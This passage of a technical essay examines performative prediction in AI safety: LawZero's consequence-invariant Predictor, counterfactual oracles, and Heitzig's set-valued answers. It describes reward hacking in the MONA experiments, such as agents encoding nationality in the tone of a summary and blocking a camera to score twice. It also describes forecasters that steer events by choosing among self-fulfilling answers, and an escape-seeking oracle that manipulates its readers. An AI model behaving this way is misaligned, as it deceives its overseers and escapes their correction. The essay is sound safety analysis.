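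The Predictor then has to infer whether the claim is true. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record. For any claim the record reports, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. The safety of the deposits is therefore one possible explanation of the chairman's words, and a wish to calm people is another. LawZero's overview *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Ordinary training would lead a model to repeat the claim, whereas contextualised training would mainly teach the model about the people making it. A thumbs-up would likewise only be evidence that a user liked an answer, so users' ratings would lose their special role.

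Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also assume, subject to experimental checks, that a Predictor with enough data will explain most claims through facts about the world and give those facts their intended meaning. If it took "the deposits are safe" to mean "people in authority say that the deposits are safe", then when asked whether the deposits are safe, it would estimate whether people in authority say so.

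### What training may not reward

The central rule is that developers may not reward or rank a Predictor based on the realised, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. This applies to the training loss, the updates to the network and the choice between checkpoints (versions saved during training). Error measured after deployment counts as a consequence, so developers may compare checkpoints only by how well they fit the fixed dataset.

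In the informal description by Fornasiere and colleagues, consequence invariance means that no utility function over the downstream effects of predictions may affect the estimator or any update. They point out that even a classifier can break this kind of neutrality if its designers give double weight to errors on one class, whereas training with a log-likelihood score introduces no preference between classes.

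The rule mentions predicted consequences because the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers. Training could therefore reward influence before anyone deployed anything. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the Predictor's answers into two groups. Q_past covers the dataset, its causes and the mechanisms that explain it, while Q_future covers later events, including the effects of deployment. The loss is then

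J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

The stop-gradient operator sg lets a value pass forward through the calculation but prevents errors from passing back. The network can use its beliefs about depositors to forecast what will happen to a bank, but the loss on that forecast can't change those beliefs. Without the operator, training might favour the belief that depositors panic easily, because panicking depositors make the outcome easier to predict.

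The construction assumes that the mechanisms behind future events also operated in the past. In the bank example, depositors would have to react to next year's forecasts as they did to earlier ones, which may be false if they trust the new forecaster far more than the old one. Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem to ensure that a Predictor answers accurately about the effects of outputs it did not give. Bengio and colleagues propose deliberately creating small cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the dataset. This would provide some evidence, though results from small cases may not carry over to a bank run.

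### Shuffling the future

Under the formal definition, a Predictor is consequence-invariant if it treats two futures alike whenever the evidence gives no reason to distinguish them. For example, if somebody will toss a fair coin in 2030, swapping heads and tails in every possible world changes neither the past nor any prior probability. The Predictor should therefore give the same answer to a question and to its swapped version. If it gave heads 0.6, it would also have to give tails 0.6, but the two probabilities must sum to 1, so it must answer 0.5.

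To generalise this, let Ω be the set of all possible worlds. A consequence shuffle σ pairs each world in Ω with exactly one world and meets two conditions:

- P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for every event E, so the shuffle preserves the prior;
- each world and its shuffled counterpart agree on every past variable.

The past here includes the dataset, anything that could have caused it and the causal models themselves. The future includes every prediction that the system deploys. Bengio and colleagues define invariance at three levels, and each definition has to hold for every shuffle:

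| What is invariant | Condition |
|---|---|
| The Predictor | Q(σy \| σx) = Q(y \| x) |
| The training loss | J(σQ) = J(Q) |
| The training process | ν(σQ_t \| σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t \| Q_{t−1}) |

In the last row, ν is the probability of moving from one Predictor to the next in a training step. Shuffling the Predictor before the step would give the shuffled version of what training would otherwise have produced.

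The posterior passes the first test, and the proof is short. By definition,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σx and σy and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).

A shuffle leaves the past alone, so σDₙ is the same as Dₙ. The numerator is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled event "x and y and Dₙ", and the denominator that of the shuffled event "x and Dₙ". Shuffling does not change prior probabilities, so

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(x and y and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

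A Predictor can pass the test without being accurate, for example by always answering 0.5. A partly trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors and fail. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues asked for invariance in both the learned estimator and its updates. By July, Bengio and colleagues considered invariance in the estimator too much to hope for during training, and required it only of the training loss and the training process.

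### A walk that the forecaster can steer

The paper illustrates the definition with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor forecasts the probability q of a step to the right. Once the system has released the forecast, the marker moves right with probability q, or with the nearest allowed probability if q lies outside the range from 1/4 to 3/4. (The inequality printed in the paper would give 1 − q, but the surrounding text requires q, and the symmetry argument works either way.)

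Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is then correct, so a Predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. For example, it could bring the marker to +5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker is left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is right of +5.

Now consider a shuffle that reverses every future random draw and replaces each deployed forecast q with 1 − q. This exchanges left and right, so position z becomes −z. It preserves the prior as long as the prior treats all deployed forecasts as equally likely. An invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

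Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

The forecasts at +3 and −3 must therefore add up to 1. The rule that steers towards +5 forecasts 3/4 at both positions, so it fails this condition.

One rule that satisfies the equation everywhere steers the marker towards zero. It forecasts 1/4 at every positive position, 3/4 at every negative one and 1/2 at zero. In the long run, the marker would spend about 78 per cent of its time within one step of zero. A marker moving at random would be about eight steps from zero on average after a hundred moves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry can't prevent steering towards a target that it leaves in place. Such a target might matter a great deal, for instance if zero stood for no change in a share price.

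In the paper's second example, the marker moves around a ring with no such special point, and after deployment a random shift makes every position equally likely. Shuffles can then turn any position into any other, so an invariant Predictor cannot favour any of them. More generally, the protection's strength depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's language can express them, which the paper does not analyse.

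The mirror symmetry does not detect another kind of steering that matters more for an estimator. Suppose developers broke the rules and kept whichever Predictor had the lowest log loss after deployment. On the number line, a forecast of 1/4 or 3/4 has an average loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for 1/2, so the developers would favour Predictors that push the marker hard in either direction. A Predictor and its mirror image would score equally, so the symmetry would not reveal this selection. Bengio and colleagues forbid such selection in words, and some other shuffle may rule it out formally, but the paper does not work through the case.

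The definition also depends on the prior. If the prior had been certain that the deployed forecasts would follow the +5 rule, that rule would be the Bayesian answer and would count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues concede that any definition the posterior satisfies will be sensitive to the prior in this way.

### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Even if training never rewards influence, it might by chance produce a Predictor whose errors add up to serious harm. The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this. Designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system's escape from human oversight. The Predictor itself serves as the guardrail here. It estimates how much releasing each answer would raise the chance of H, and the system withholds the answer if the estimated increase is too large.

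A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail in place, releasing its answers over a whole deployment would raise the log-odds of H by more than a threshold A_safe, compared with releasing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent is about one unit. The definition uses probabilities from the posterior Pₙ, so a hazard that is not evident from the data does not count.

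Now sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when developers initialise networks at random. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction within a band. After any number of training steps,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof only requires a weighted average. Within each band, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times its starting value, which is at most R_shell. The fraction is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the average over bands, however training distributes Predictors among them.

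If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If R_shell is one in a thousand and C_bad is 10,000, the upper bound is 10, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 1. Formally, the premise requires only that C_bad be finite. Some finite value always exists if the number of bands is finite and, as the paper assumes, training never produces a Predictor that was impossible at the start, because training can't make a fraction larger than 1. The safety case therefore depends on C_bad being much smaller than 1/R_shell, and the support for that is informal.

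Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they consider would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

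The independence assumption matters enormously, however. A Predictor that generally underestimates slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors from that one false belief. If 1 per cent of Predictors held it, the fraction would be 10⁻² rather than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Raymond D, commenting online on the earlier Scientist AI proposal, made the related point that mismatches between a system's world model and reality could act like persistent goals, even if the system had no hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misreading in the direction of H would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare because it would conflict with related evidence and the training loss would penalise the conflict.

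The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence invariance. Training gets no signal about which Predictors would cause harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous ones only if danger were correlated with something that training does respond to, such as how well a Predictor fits the data. Critics suspect that it is. One reader of the online essay *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objected that developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations, which gives the predictors no reason to scheme. The reply was that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* likewise predicts that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

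If the reply is right, training could favour consequentialists even if it never used the consequences of predictions, and C_bad might be large. Bengio and colleagues answer that an internal optimiser would still have to make coordinated errors to get past the guardrail, and that nothing in training would reward those errors. This is reasonable if the optimiser's plans need many false answers, but less reassuring if it could do harm by choosing between correct answers, as the office could by publishing 0.95 instead of 0.30.

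Developers can't compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. They also can't draw random networks and count the dangerous ones, because random networks almost never have the low loss of a trained Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching adversarially for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest checking whether gradients or other quantities available to the training algorithm can be used to predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If so, C_bad may be large.

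The paper leaves other gaps. Its safety case must also assume that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that a training loss that rewards preferred futures would fail the formal test of invariance, but they leave the exact relationship between that test and the informal rule to future work. They also have not shown that their stop-gradient construction passes the test. Outsiders would find invariance hard to check from a Predictor's answers, since they would need to identify a symmetry that moves the events they care about. Bengio and colleagues hope to write a training loss that has the property by definition.

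### From one training run to the next

These rules govern a single training run, but developers will want newer Predictors trained on newer data. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors. Later they allow developers to add observed consequences of deployment to the next run's dataset, as ordinary contextualised records. These positions are compatible only if the records serve purely as evidence. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse a sequence of runs, so the following steps are inferences from their definitions.

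A second training run starts later than the first, so its dataset can include the first Predictor's forecasts and the events that followed. The shuffles for the second run leave both unchanged, so that run can be perfectly invariant however much the first Predictor influenced events. Proving that each run is invariant would therefore not prove that the whole sequence is.

Adding records to the dataset does not in itself reward a Predictor for influencing outcomes. Suppose the office publishes a forecast of 0.95 and the bank fails. If the dataset includes the forecast, the second Predictor can learn that banks tend to fail after such forecasts, which is true. It has to rely on its prior and on records from other banks to estimate what would have happened after a forecast of 0.30. This is the echo chamber of repeated retraining, but not optimisation pressure, because the second Predictor is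 still the one that best fits the evidence. However, the first Predictor helped create that evidence, which weakens the paper's assumption that the dataset is neutral.

Optimisation pressure arises when people choose between designs by their results. Suppose two companies train Predictors with different priors, and both Predictors satisfy every rule for a single run. The first company's forecasts tend to settle at 0.30 and the second's at 0.95. The second company's forecasts have a lower average log loss, so its product looks more accurate. Customers buy it for that reason, and both companies base their next design on it. The market has rewarded influence even though no training run did, so it has the same role as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

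This selection can build up only if later Predictors inherit whatever made earlier ones influential. LawZero plans to start the Predictor from random weights, which would stop a new version from inheriting a tendency through the old network's weights. It could still inherit one through the prior, the network design, the contextualisation software or the choice of sources. If developers fine-tuned the previous Predictor to save money, the new version could again inherit tendencies directly through the weights.

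Choosing between finished Predictors applies weak optimisation pressure compared with training itself. If k separately trained Predictors each have at most probability b of being dangerous, the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most k × b, so no selection rule can have a higher chance of picking a dangerous one. With ten candidates in each of twenty generations, the risk is at most 200b, or two in 10,000 if b is one in a million.

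This calculation requires the original bound to hold in every generation. If developers redesign the training process in response to deployment results, they may change both R_shell and C_bad. The posterior must also remain safe after learning from a world that earlier Predictors influenced. The calculation also ignores effects that fall short of the paper's definition of danger. For example, choosing one of ten candidates conveys at most about 3.3 bits of information, which is far too little to specify an elaborate plan but enough to favour bold forecasters over cautious ones year after year.

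Benchmarks can create the same optimisation pressure even when every score comes from fixed data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) argue that public benchmarks act as performative feedback from scientists to the developers of AI research assistants. Models improve most in the areas that benchmarks cover, which could steer science towards a monoculture. They propose keeping benchmarks diverse by making scores on each one hard to predict from existing evaluations. Their argument is philosophical and they do not measure the effect, but it points to a loophole in LawZero's rules, which permit static evaluation suites. If customers' experience with one Predictor determines which questions go into the next suite, the results of deployment will help determine which Predictor is kept.

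Developers could reduce this pressure by comparing designs on forecasts kept sealed until the events are over. Such forecasts can't have influenced the outcomes, so their accuracy is safe to reward. Customers would still judge the product by the forecasts they saw, which LawZero's training rules can't prevent.

### What happens when outcome feedback is removed

The best experimental evidence on such training comes from agents. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it ignores later rewards when crediting an action. The immediate reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, which the overseer must make without seeing how the action turned out.

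This training is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues focused on hacks that need at least two steps and compared the methods in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid.

| Environment | Multi-step hack | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
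|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming task, then write the code (10 runs per method) | Write correct but trivial tests that bad code can pass | High training reward, poor results on independent tests | Lower training reward, better results on independent tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary (5 runs per method) | Hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | Higher score than is possible without using nationality | Roughly the best score possible without it |
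| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with a box, then score twice | Blocks the camera when the planning horizon is long enough | Does not learn to block it |

In the loan task, the sign of an applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but its average penalty soon fell below 0.002 out of 1 under both methods. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the applicant's nationality to test whether the decisions still depended on it. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. In one example, the ordinary agent described the same teacher's finances more negatively when she was English than when she was Welsh.

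Both methods received the same rewards in the two language-model tasks. They differed only in whether a reward for the second step could reinforce the first, so the comparison is good evidence that removing this reinforcement changes behaviour. But the tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed them to make hacking possible, so the results do not show how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

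The benefit can easily disappear, as it did in another experiment where Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with an outcome. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the success of that decision became the summary's approval score. The agent still learned myopically and could not coordinate with its later self, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. An estimator would face the same problem if developers scored its answers by how well they worked for a fixed downstream system.

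Myopia alone would not protect the bank either. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that simply contains the expected test results. A forecast that helps cause a bank's failure and then earns credit for predicting it is also a one-step hack. LawZero's rule is stricter than MONA's because it removes an answer's effects from the score for that same answer.

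Removing outcome feedback may also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

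LawZero's case is still mainly theoretical. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work on the system was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. Robert Wiblin, summarising his interview with Bengio, says that LawZero has raised about $35 million and that training a full-scale system from scratch would be expensive. Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective and contextualised data could give some comparative evidence on safety and accuracy. But that model would already have learned to imitate goal-directed people, so the experiment could not test the part of the safety argument that relies on a random start.

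## Choosing one answer when several would come true

Even if the estimator never got credit for influencing events, the bank's office would still have to choose between 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, each of which would come true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a highly trusted stock market oracle that could have the same problem if traders would make more than one price forecast come true.

Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that stop-gradient training leads a system to self-consistent answers. The bank case has three such answers, so this training does not settle which one the system gives.

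The older debate was about whether any such answer exists. Karl Popper added to Morgenstern's doubts and gave the name "Oedipus effect" to a prediction's influence on the event it predicts. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon based their 1954 existence proofs on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability a graph is enough to show that an answer exists. Since g(p) lies between 0 and 1, the difference g(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If g has no jumps, the difference must therefore be zero somewhere. For the bank, the difference is +0.154 at p = 0 and −0.013 at p = 1, and it crosses zero three times in between.

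The proofs put no upper limit on the number of crossings. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this the real danger, because a capable system left to choose between correct forecasts could learn to use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers. He does not object to a forecast changing events, since people consult forecasts in order to act on them.

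### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

One remedy is to make the forecaster disregard how its answer affects readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is extremely intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

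After each answer, a random draw decides whether to erase it. Usually it survives. The operators then shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read what it wrote. On the rare occasions when the draw erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule S. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. A manipulative answer needs a reader, and the reward is zero whenever there is one. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

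Suppose the office asks about 1,000 banks and erases each forecast with probability 1 per cent. About 10 forecasts go unread and are scored, while people read the other 990. Every answer's expected reward is a hundredth of what it would be if all forecasts were erased, so the same answer is still best. Learning is slower, because it takes about 10,000 questions to get 100 scored forecasts. If a bank has a 0.20 chance of failing when the office gives no forecast, the oracle learns to answer 0.20. It isn't rewarded for comparing the effects of 0.30 and 0.95. Once depositors read 0.20, the true probability rises to about 0.23.

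*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this design with two linked copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy, but the reward depends only on the other copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing actual events.

The design works only if the automatic system can measure the outcome after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody has to try the treatment even though nobody has read the forecast. People must also not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If they did, they would read the second answer 99 per cent of the time, and the first oracle would be forecasting a world with a published forecast.

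*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the AI uses for planning. Users then never lose a real answer, but the system loses the real unread cases that could have corrected its model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use an experiment with 26 fictional companies to show that forecasts can be wrong when they ignore how readers will react. They trained a small neural network to forecast each company's profit, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read the forecast. If people did read it, the profit became 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, but not on published ones. For example, if a company would make 6 with its forecast unread, the network would forecast 6, but publishing that forecast would raise the profit to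 7.8. By the same formula, a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes a world the reader is not in. Anyone who reads the forecast knows that its premise, "nobody reads this", is false, and already knew it would be when asking. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast does not describe the situation they are in.

The objection is convincing for a depositor who wants to know how safe the bank is now that everyone has seen the figure, but less so when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A regulator can use "0.20 if we publish nothing" as a baseline for deciding whether to step in. But depositors who are used to a weekly forecast may take a missing one as bad news, and the oracle's baseline would then include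 the effects of their alarm.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the system to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This keeps elaborate manipulation out of the message, but people still read the answer before the outcome determines its score. If 0.30 and 0.95 are both on the list, the oracle could still determine whether the bank fails by choosing between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

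### Publishing as an intervention

LawZero's 2026 work uses a different kind of counterfactual: it asks the estimator what would follow each possible forecast. Heitzig groups this proposal with the oracles that assume nobody reads the answer, but his objection applies only to those oracles. Once the office has published 0.30, a question about what happens after it publishes 0.30 is about the world its readers are in.

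Bengio and colleagues write publication as the intervention do(answer = q), so their condition for a self-consistent answer becomes

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

The Scaffold can search for such values by trying every figure from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. For each one, it queries the Predictor for the probability of failure if that figure were published, and it keeps the figures that match the Predictor's estimate. For the bank it would keep 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95. The Predictor only answers these 101 queries, so the choice arises in the Scaffold.

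If no figure matches, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to release one that makes the residual, the gap between the two sides of the equation, as small as possible. This can go badly when, as in the earlier example, a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast reaches 0.5. The probability of failure is then 0.8 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.1 for the rest. Among forecasts given to two decimal places, 0.49 has the smallest residual, 0.31, while 0.50 has a residual of 0.40. A Scaffold that minimises only the residual would therefore publish 0.49 and leave the bank with a 0.8 chance of failing, even though publishing 0.50 would have triggered the rescue.

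When several figures would come true, the Scaffold has to choose between them using its audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues list the training loss, calibration on the fixed dataset, the size of the residual, static evaluation suites, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm among the acceptable criteria. Most of these don't distinguish between the bank's three answers. The training loss and calibration describe the Predictor as a whole, so they are the same whichever figure the Scaffold releases, and the residual is zero for all three. The harm estimates do differ, so if the designers have named bank failure as the harmful event, the Scaffold chooses 0.30.

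The guardrail then compares that figure with the bank's chance of failing when the office publishes nothing. If that chance is 0.20, publishing 0.30 raises the log-odds of failure by 0.54. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block even 0.30, the lowest self-consistent forecast. With a threshold of 1, it would release 0.30 but still block 0.60 and 0.95, which raise the log-odds by 1.8 and 4.3.

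A few months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested breaking ties without regard to consequences, by picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain answer, the rule selects 0.60 for the bank, the unstable answer. The same can easily happen in other cases, because an unstable answer lies between the two stable ones and is often closer to one half than either.

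### Is the less harmful answer a goal?

Choosing 0.30 because it makes failure less likely is optimisation pressure. Bengio and colleagues do not deny this, and describe the guarded system as "intentionally consequence-sensitive". The rule is therefore a goal, but people have written it down outside the Predictor.

Writing the rule down lets auditors read it, test it on invented cases and change it, which they can't easily do with a preference encoded in a network's weights. The rule's effects also don't flow back into the Predictor's training. Because the rule selects only among answers that would be correct, it can't make the bank look safer than it will be after publication.

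That last restriction rules out less than it seems to, because an office that forecasts for a hundred such banks can choose among 3¹⁰⁰ combinations of correct forecasts. It could determine whether the banking system stays fairly calm or collapses without publishing a wrong forecast. In the example of the marker on a number line, a Scaffold that preferred the marker near +5 could release forecasts that steer it there, which is what consequence invariance was meant to stop the Predictor from doing. The invariance rule would not prevent this because it applies to the Predictor's training, not to the Scaffold.

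Much therefore depends on how well the designers define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think the definition need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. But when the Scaffold also uses predicted harm to break ties, the definition determines which forecast people read. If it counts every bank failure as harm, the Scaffold will favour forecasts that keep an insolvent bank open, even if depositors lose more when it closes later. Who writes the tie-breaking rule therefore matters as much as whether the rule is explicit.

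Openness about the rule may also change the answers. Depositors who learn that the office always publishes the calmest self-consistent figure may trust 0.30 less than before. The Predictor would then have to estimate how depositors who know the rule will react, and there might no longer be a calm self-consistent answer.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes avoiding the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, called a credal set, instead of a single probability. Let f(C) be the true probability of the event once people have heard the set C. If C contains only one probability p, f(C) equals g(p). The empty set ∅ stands for declining to answer, so f(∅) is the probability of the event when the oracle gives no answer.

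The requirement that f(C) lies in C, so that what happens is among the values announced, is too weak to determine which set to announce. The set from 0 to 1 always meets it. In the bank example, {0.30} and {0.95} also meet it, but they share no members, so there is no smallest acceptable set and somebody would again have to choose.

The stronger requirement takes account of what readers may do with a set. Someone who hears "0.30 or 0.95" may settle on 0.95 and act on that alone. A set is strongly self-consistent if

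C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here C′ is any subset of C that a reader might adopt, including C itself and the empty set. Every choice of C′ must lead to a probability in C, and every probability in C must result from at least one choice of C′.

We can find the smallest set of this kind using a map F, where F(C) is the set of all probabilities that the readings of C would produce. A larger C permits more readings, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a map with this property has a least fixed point, the smallest set for which F(C) = C. Unlike the 1954 proofs, the theorem doesn't require continuity, and it identifies one answer rather than showing only that some answer exists.

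Heitzig would have the oracle report this least fixed point, which leaves the system nothing to choose. The rule doesn't favour high or low probabilities, and if the answer doesn't influence events, the set shrinks to the ordinary single estimate.

His worked example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. The reaction to a single figure is

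g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent single answers are therefore 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The slopes there are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.8 is the tipping point between them. Ambiguity unsettles the founder and draws the outcome towards 0.4, which is also her chance of success if the oracle says nothing. For a set with midpoint m and width w, measured between its lowest and highest members,

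f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The calculation begins with the empty set and applies F repeatedly:

| Round | Readings of the previous set | Values now in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer | 0.40 |
| 2 | No answer; 0.40 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| 3 | No answer; 0.40; 0.31; both figures | 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.27 |

In the third round, a reader who settles on 0.31 brings the probability down to 0.23, while one who keeps both figures in mind brings it to 0.27. Continuing in this way, Heitzig obtains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus sparse, separate points up to 0.40. The optimistic answers 0.8 and 0.9 never appear, because the process starts at 0.4, below the tipping point of 0.8, and falls towards the pessimistic answers.

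Heitzig's even-handed variant starts from the no-answer value and all the self-consistent single answers, then finds the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains them. For the startup, that set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

Both rules leave the oracle without discretion, but they affect the founder differently. By the formula for f, her chance of success is about 0.22 after the minimal answer and 0.41 after the even-handed one, compared with 0.40 if the oracle had given no answer. Heitzig calls the choice between the rules a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better. The choice still affects outcomes, but the designer makes it once, in advance and for all questions, which leaves much less room for steering than choosing case by case.

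A scattered set is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be unbroken intervals. Suppose that g is continuous and never falls as p rises, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the single figures within it. The minimal interval then runs from the no-answer probability to the stable answer that repeated correction would reach from there. The startup breaks the condition on ranges because of its pull towards 0.4, but the bank's depositors could plausibly satisfy it. If the bank's chance of failing is 0.20 when the office says nothing, the office would announce 0.20 to 0.30.

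The interval is 0.30 to 0.59 if the no-answer probability is 0.59, but 0.61 to 0.95 if it is 0.61. Heitzig argues that the other stable answer can be left out because someone who honestly started from the no-answer probability would never reach it. But an error of two percentage points in estimating that probability would turn a fairly reassuring announcement into an alarming one.

Sets also have to fit into systems designed to take a single number. Heitzig notes that LawZero's Scaffold releases a single output. He suggests that a guardrail could use the upper end of a range of harm estimates to decide whether to release an answer, abstain or defer. A person with money in the bank still has to stay or withdraw, and will probably settle on some figure within the range. This leaves the choice to someone who is entitled to have preferences about the outcome. However, the definition of strong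 self-consistency assumes that all readers settle on the same narrower set. Some depositors might well act on 0.30 and others on 0.95, and the theorem does not cover the result.

### Reactions to answers that nobody announced

LawZero's Scaffold and Heitzig's sets both depend on knowing how people would react to announcements the office never makes, and the office's records contain no outcomes for those announcements. Heitzig, like Fornasiere and colleagues, counts this as an open question. Sets require even more of this knowledge, because there are 5,151 possible intervals with endpoints in whole percentage points and the office can announce only one at a time.

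*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when ordinary records can reveal such reactions. Each record contains a person's features X, the prediction a deployed model made and the outcome Y. The goal is to learn what the average outcome would have been for people with given features if the model had predicted something else.

They prove that this can't in general be determined from the records if the deployed model is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same prediction for the same features. Suppose a model always predicts 2x for a person with feature x, and the outcome is always 3x. The outcome might be 3x whatever the model predicts, or it might be x plus the prediction. Both explanations fit every record, however many there are. They differ only when the model predicts something other than 2x. If it predicted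 zero, for example, the outcome would be 3x under the first explanation and x under the second.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records do contain the answer:

- The model adds random noise to its predictions, so that similar people receive different ones.
- The model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes, and the prediction's effect is linear and simply adds to that relationship.
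- The model gives discrete outputs, such as "high risk" and "low risk", and the effects of features and predictions simply add together. People just above and just below the cut-off are then nearly alike but receive different predictions.

An experiment tested these results on census data about income, with simulated effects of the predictions on outcomes. When the two influences could not be separated in the records, giving a learning algorithm the old predictions as an extra input made its forecasts worse under a new model. In each of the three favourable situations, the extra input let it forecast accurately under the new model. The simulated effects had the form assumed in the theory, so the experiment doesn't show that real reactions behave this way.

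Random noise needs the weakest assumptions, but it can be hard to justify. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that a lender would in effect have to give applicants random interest rates, which regulation does not currently allow. The office would sometimes have to publish 0.95 for a bank that would otherwise probably survive. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures are a milder experiment of the same kind. Withholding 1 per cent of forecasts at random gives evidence about what happens when no forecast is published, which could help to estimate Heitzig's f(∅), but it gives no evidence about the effect of publishing 0.95.

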